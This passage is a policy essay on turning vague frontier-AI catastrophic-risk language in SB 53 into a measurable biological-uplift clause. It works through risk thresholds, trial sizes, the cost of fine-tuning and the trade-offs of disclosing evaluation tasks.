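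Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also recommend using different measures for different decisions, with compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be, would help companies decide where to set the capability thresholds.

They don't want companies to base release decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still highly unreliable and a company that has to stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Their examples from other industries show how exact a limit can be where regulators trust the estimates. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of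 death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Heron's developer has no comparable accident record on which to base its estimates.

This is a problem for a strict rule on release, because "unreasonable risk" requires such an estimate. A regulator could rely partly on something easier to observe, such as whether skilled outsiders get past the safeguards in 1,000 hours of trying.

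A developer might object to staged duties because customers and insurers may avoid a model that "could" help with a weapon, even when the report itself has few legal consequences. People who prefer broad readings throughout might worry that the strict rule comes too late for a model that employees already use without filters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that capability thresholds determine what developers must do but do little to settle who may get the capability. A rule on release could fill this gap by letting vetted laboratories use a version of Heron that the public can't.

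### A clause with its choices written out

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has yet specified acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system meets the limit. For biological weapons, a legislature could replace SB 53's "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" with an invented clause like this:

> A frontier model has a covered biological capability if people with a basic technical background can use it to complete a listed task within two days at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than similar people who have the internet but no AI model. This standard applies to the model with its safeguards removed and after any fine-tuning that costs less than $100,000. A developer shall treat its model as having this capability unless a trial shows with 95 percent confidence that the gain is smaller. The developer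 must have filed the plan for that trial with the state beforehand.

The circumstances are cheap fine-tuning and no safeguards, and each person has two days to try. The required gain is 10 points over a baseline of people using the internet without AI. The last sentence sets the standard of evidence and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company can't escape the clause by testing badly. Heron meets the clause even without fine-tuning.

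The figure of 10 points needs a justification, and the method that Koessler and colleagues describe could supply one. The legislature would first choose a limit on risk, such as a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a model leads to an additional mass-casualty attack. It would then estimate how a gain in the trial leads to attacks. Suppose 20 people a year would attempt the task with murderous intent, and one in 2,000 of those who complete it would go on to carry out an attack. With g as the gain, the added yearly risk is approximately

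20 × g × 1/2,000 = g/100.

This reaches one in 1,000 when g is 10 percent. But if 200 people would try instead of 20, the threshold should be 1 point. Nobody knows how many would try, so the clause would define a precise test with a threshold based on a guess. Applying "could pose a catastrophic risk" requires the same guess, which each developer makes privately.

The standard of evidence also affects how large a trial a developer needs. If 5 percent of people succeed without the model, a model that gives no help would need a trial of about 60 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of passing. A model with a true gain of 5 percentage points, well within the limit, would need about 340 per group. A developer that can't afford the larger trial would have to accept safeguards that the clause isn't meant to require.

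### What precision costs

In two years, $100,000 may buy far more fine-tuning than it does today, so the clause would gradually cover more models without anyone deciding that it should. SB 53 has a yearly review, but in AGORA's copy of the Act it covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to add the new clause to that list, and even then the Department of Technology could only recommend a change.

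The EU's experience suggests that such updates can be slow even when an official body has the power to make them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note made the compute threshold a priority for review, while the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority. The threshold had not changed by early December.

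An exact clause also tells a developer what it has to beat. A model whose true gain is exactly 10 points has about a 5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck. If its developer runs ten trials and submits the best, that chance rises to

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Filing the plan beforehand helps only if the state also requires the results of every trial. Some other attempts to stay under the limit would be welcome. For example, if a developer makes the safeguards so hard to remove that fine-tuning costs $110,000, the model falls outside part of the clause, but misuse also becomes more expensive.

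Disclosure is the hardest drawback to avoid. Attackers could learn from a public list of tasks which stage experts consider the main obstacle, and from the trial results which model helps most with it. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, without requiring them to publish the records. A legislature can't black out parts of its own statute, so to keep the tasks secret it would have to put them in a confidential annex.

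Outsiders could still learn something from the choices a developer made. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, observes that providers don't have to disclose what they count as a conclusive evaluation or how they decide when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Heron's developer could then publish how many people took part, how long they had, what the fine-tuning cost and why the testing ended, while keeping the task secret. A reader could check whether the trial was large enough, but would have to trust the state that the task was the right one.
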